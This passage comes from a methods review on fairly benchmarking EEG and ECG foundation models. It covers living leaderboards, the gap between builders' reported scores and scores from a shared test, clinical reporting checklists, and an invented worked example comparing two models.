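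Berger and colleagues recommend leaving out diagnoses with too few positive test cases, which seems to contradict the rule that papers should publish everything. A team can follow both by setting the minimum number of cases beforehand, excluding rarer diagnoses from the average, and listing the results for those diagnoses in an appendix.

### Living leaderboards

Most benchmarks are published once, in a paper, and go out of date as new models arrive. Guetschel and colleagues propose a leaderboard that can be updated with new models. Builders would upload a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the benchmark's software would test it automatically, without anyone having to rerun older models. A public document with numbered versions would set out the datasets, splits and metrics, and a steering committee would decide on changes. The team has experience from organising a 2025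 EEG competition with over 1,000 participants.

Numbered versions of a test help only if the organisers rerun every model after each change. Otherwise, the leaderboard would mix scores from different tests, as a table with copied results does.

The proposed test uses the same learning rate and type of head for all models, but keeps each model's own way of scaling the signal. The next table compares the resulting scores with those the models' builders reported, averaged over the datasets for which Guetschel and colleagues list both.

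| Model | Datasets with both scores | Builders' scores | Shared test, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 2 | 62.3 | 40.1 |
| EEGPT | 2 | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| CBraMod | 5 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| REVE | 9 | 60.9 | 40.3 |

Three of the four models lost about 20 points. The splits, heads and training recipes may all differ, so the losses don't show that the builders exaggerated. But the losses were uneven. On the emotion dataset FACED, the builders' scores for REVE and CBraMod were 51.0 and 49.5, almost a tie. In the shared test they were 18.3 and 5.7, so REVE led by nearly 13 points. Jeon and colleagues would treat such scores as lower bounds, but readers who see them on a leaderboard can easily take them for a ranking. Guetschel and colleagues warn that their first results are not a definitive ranking, and they are asking other researchers for comments before they finalize the rules.

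Their initial design also has no rule on overlap between pre-training and test data, although CBraMod was pre-trained on the Temple University collection that contains TUAB. Chen and colleagues' leaderboard for EEG-Arena excludes results affected by such overlap and lets each model keep its own preprocessing. Any leaderboard that accepts new models could require builders to declare their pre-training datasets with each submission.

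### What clinical reporting guidelines cover

Clinical researchers have their own checklists for studies of medical AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives 27 items for studies of models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) has 40 items for studies of how accurately AI diagnoses a condition. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows this guideline, 14 of the 40 were added for AI.

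| Point to report | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the study compares models | Yes, if relevant | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol and registration | Yes | Yes |
| Differences between training and test data | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning | For the model under development | As part of how the test was developed |
| Equal tuning of competing models | No | No |
| Overlap with a pre-training corpus | No specific item | No specific item |
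| Untrained copy or simple baseline | No | No |

Both guidelines mention comparisons, but they mainly suit studies of one model. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one. A team could therefore tune its own model for weeks, run a competitor with default settings, describe both steps accurately and still satisfy the checklist.

Their glossary goes further than the checklist by defining test data as data from people who were not included in training, tuning or model selection. If this definition were applied to pre-training, it would rule out testing a model on recordings from its pre-training corpus or on other recordings from the same patients. An explicit checklist item would be more effective, since the builders of a foundation model may not think of its pre-training corpus as training data for the task.

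The clinical guidelines also cover points that the machine learning recommendations miss. Collins and colleagues list calibration among the measures to consider. In a well-calibrated model, for example, the condition occurs in about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk. None of the four teams' recommendations includes calibration, although a model with an excellent AUROC can still give badly wrong probabilities. STARD-AI has an item on whether the condition is as common in the test data as among the intended patients. With that information, readers would have known when seizure detectors were tested on recordings with unusually many seizures.

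A checklist makes omissions easier to notice, but it doesn't ensure that researchers do the work it lists. One completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that used acoustic features, has blank entries for sample size, registration and the study protocol.

### Objections

Repeating the pre-training takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders can't do it at all if the recordings are private. Small ECG models need less computing power, and Al-Masud and Strodthoff pre-trained each of theirs in under two days. Teams with less computing power can use a smaller corpus, but the result may hold only at that scale. A team with a private archive can pre-train its method again on a public corpus, or run a competitor's public code on its own recordings. If it can do neither, it can still make a system claim.

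Standard tests can also be unfair to unusual models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate BIOT, which expects bipolar channels, by comparing it directly with models built for other inputs. Ranking models separately by input type reduces the problem. Unusual strengths may also need their own tests. Chen and colleagues gave ten models fewer and fewer electrodes, and the four that accept any layout scored higher in most arrangements than the six that need a fixed one. A benchmark with a single standard layout would have missed much of this difference.

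Once a benchmark is popular, builders start to design and tune their models for it. PTB-XL may already be close to this point. In *BenchECG and xECG*, all the foundation models scored within 0.8 points of each other on it after fine-tuning, so a little extra tuning could decide the winner. A continuously updated leaderboard that accepts repeated entries could encourage more of this tuning. Organisers could limit the number of submissions, add new datasets regularly and keep some recordings hidden for an occasional final test.

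When benchmarks compete, a team could also pick whichever one favours its model, which is the problem benchmarks were meant to solve. Chen and colleagues list 12 for EEG foundation models, including their own, eight of them from 2026. Guetschel and colleagues argue that no existing project has the authority to set rules for the whole field, so they want a committee like the one behind BIDS, a widely used standard for organising brain data. Berger and colleagues and Lahiri and colleagues also call for a shared open framework. But every new proposal adds another candidate, and a single benchmark would make everyone depend on one set of choices. A lead that holds on several benchmarks is better evidence than a lead on one, provided the team named the benchmarks and their versions before testing.

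Another objection is that task scores reveal too little about what a model has learned. Filice and colleagues worry that an ECG model could score well by picking up quirks of a dataset instead of signs of disease. They ran frozen models on datasets from Europe, America and Asia, and found the 50 outputs that most influenced a classifier on each dataset. If many of the same outputs matter across datasets, the model is more likely to have learned something general. They also measured whether the models' representations group recordings by diagnosis or by dataset.

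Analyses of a model's representation can help explain a failure or warn of one. But they are indirect, because a model whose representation separates hospitals may still diagnose patients well in all of them. Testing the model at a new hospital directly measures how well it diagnoses patients there, so analyses of the representation should supplement task scores, not replace them.

### Models A and B under both designs

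In an invented example, model A beat model B by three percentage points on all four published datasets. A laboratory then compares them fairly. It pre-trains both models on the same recordings, tunes them equally and includes an emotion-recognition dataset that A's builders had left out. All scores are balanced accuracies in per cent.

| | Sleep staging | Abnormal EEG | Seizure detection | Motor imagery | Emotion | Average |
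|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's design | 76 | 82 | 70 | 59 | 40 | 65.4 |
| B's design | 76 | 81 | 70 | 60 | 42 | 65.8 |
| Untrained copy of A | 72 | 79 | 66 | 57 | 38 | 62.4 |
| Untrained copy of B | 72 | 78 | 66 | 58 | 40 | 62.8 |

A's design trails by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 points behind to 0.8 ahead. The result suggests that pre-training helps both designs by about three points, and that A's design has no advantage of more than about a point on this corpus and these tasks. The published three-point lead must have come mostly from something other than the design, such as A's larger corpus or better tuning. The result doesn't show that the designs would also tie with ten times as many recordings.

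A hospital then tests how well the released models flag abnormal EEGs. It gives each model the same labelled recordings and 20 training runs, and scores it on unreleased recordings from 600 patients.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model A | 78 | 84 | 81 |
| Released model B | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| Band power | 70 | 78 | 74 |

If system A scores four points higher than system B, with a paired interval from one to seven points, a reader could conclude that A is more accurate for this task at this hospital. The reader could not conclude that A would detect seizures better or be more accurate in another country. The result gives the hospital good reason to install A, but it doesn't give a laboratory any reason to copy A's architecture.

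Other results would have supported other conclusions:

| Result | What a reader could say |
|---|---|
| A's design leads by 3 points on the same corpus, interval 1 to 5 | A's design is better on this corpus and these tasks |
| A's design leads B's, but only matches its own untrained copy | A's architecture may be better, but its pre-training adds nothing measurable |
| Released A leads B by 1 point at the hospital, interval −2 to 4 | The test can't separate them, so cost or ease of use can decide |
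| Released A leads B, but band power matches A | The hospital has no reason to pay for either model for this task |
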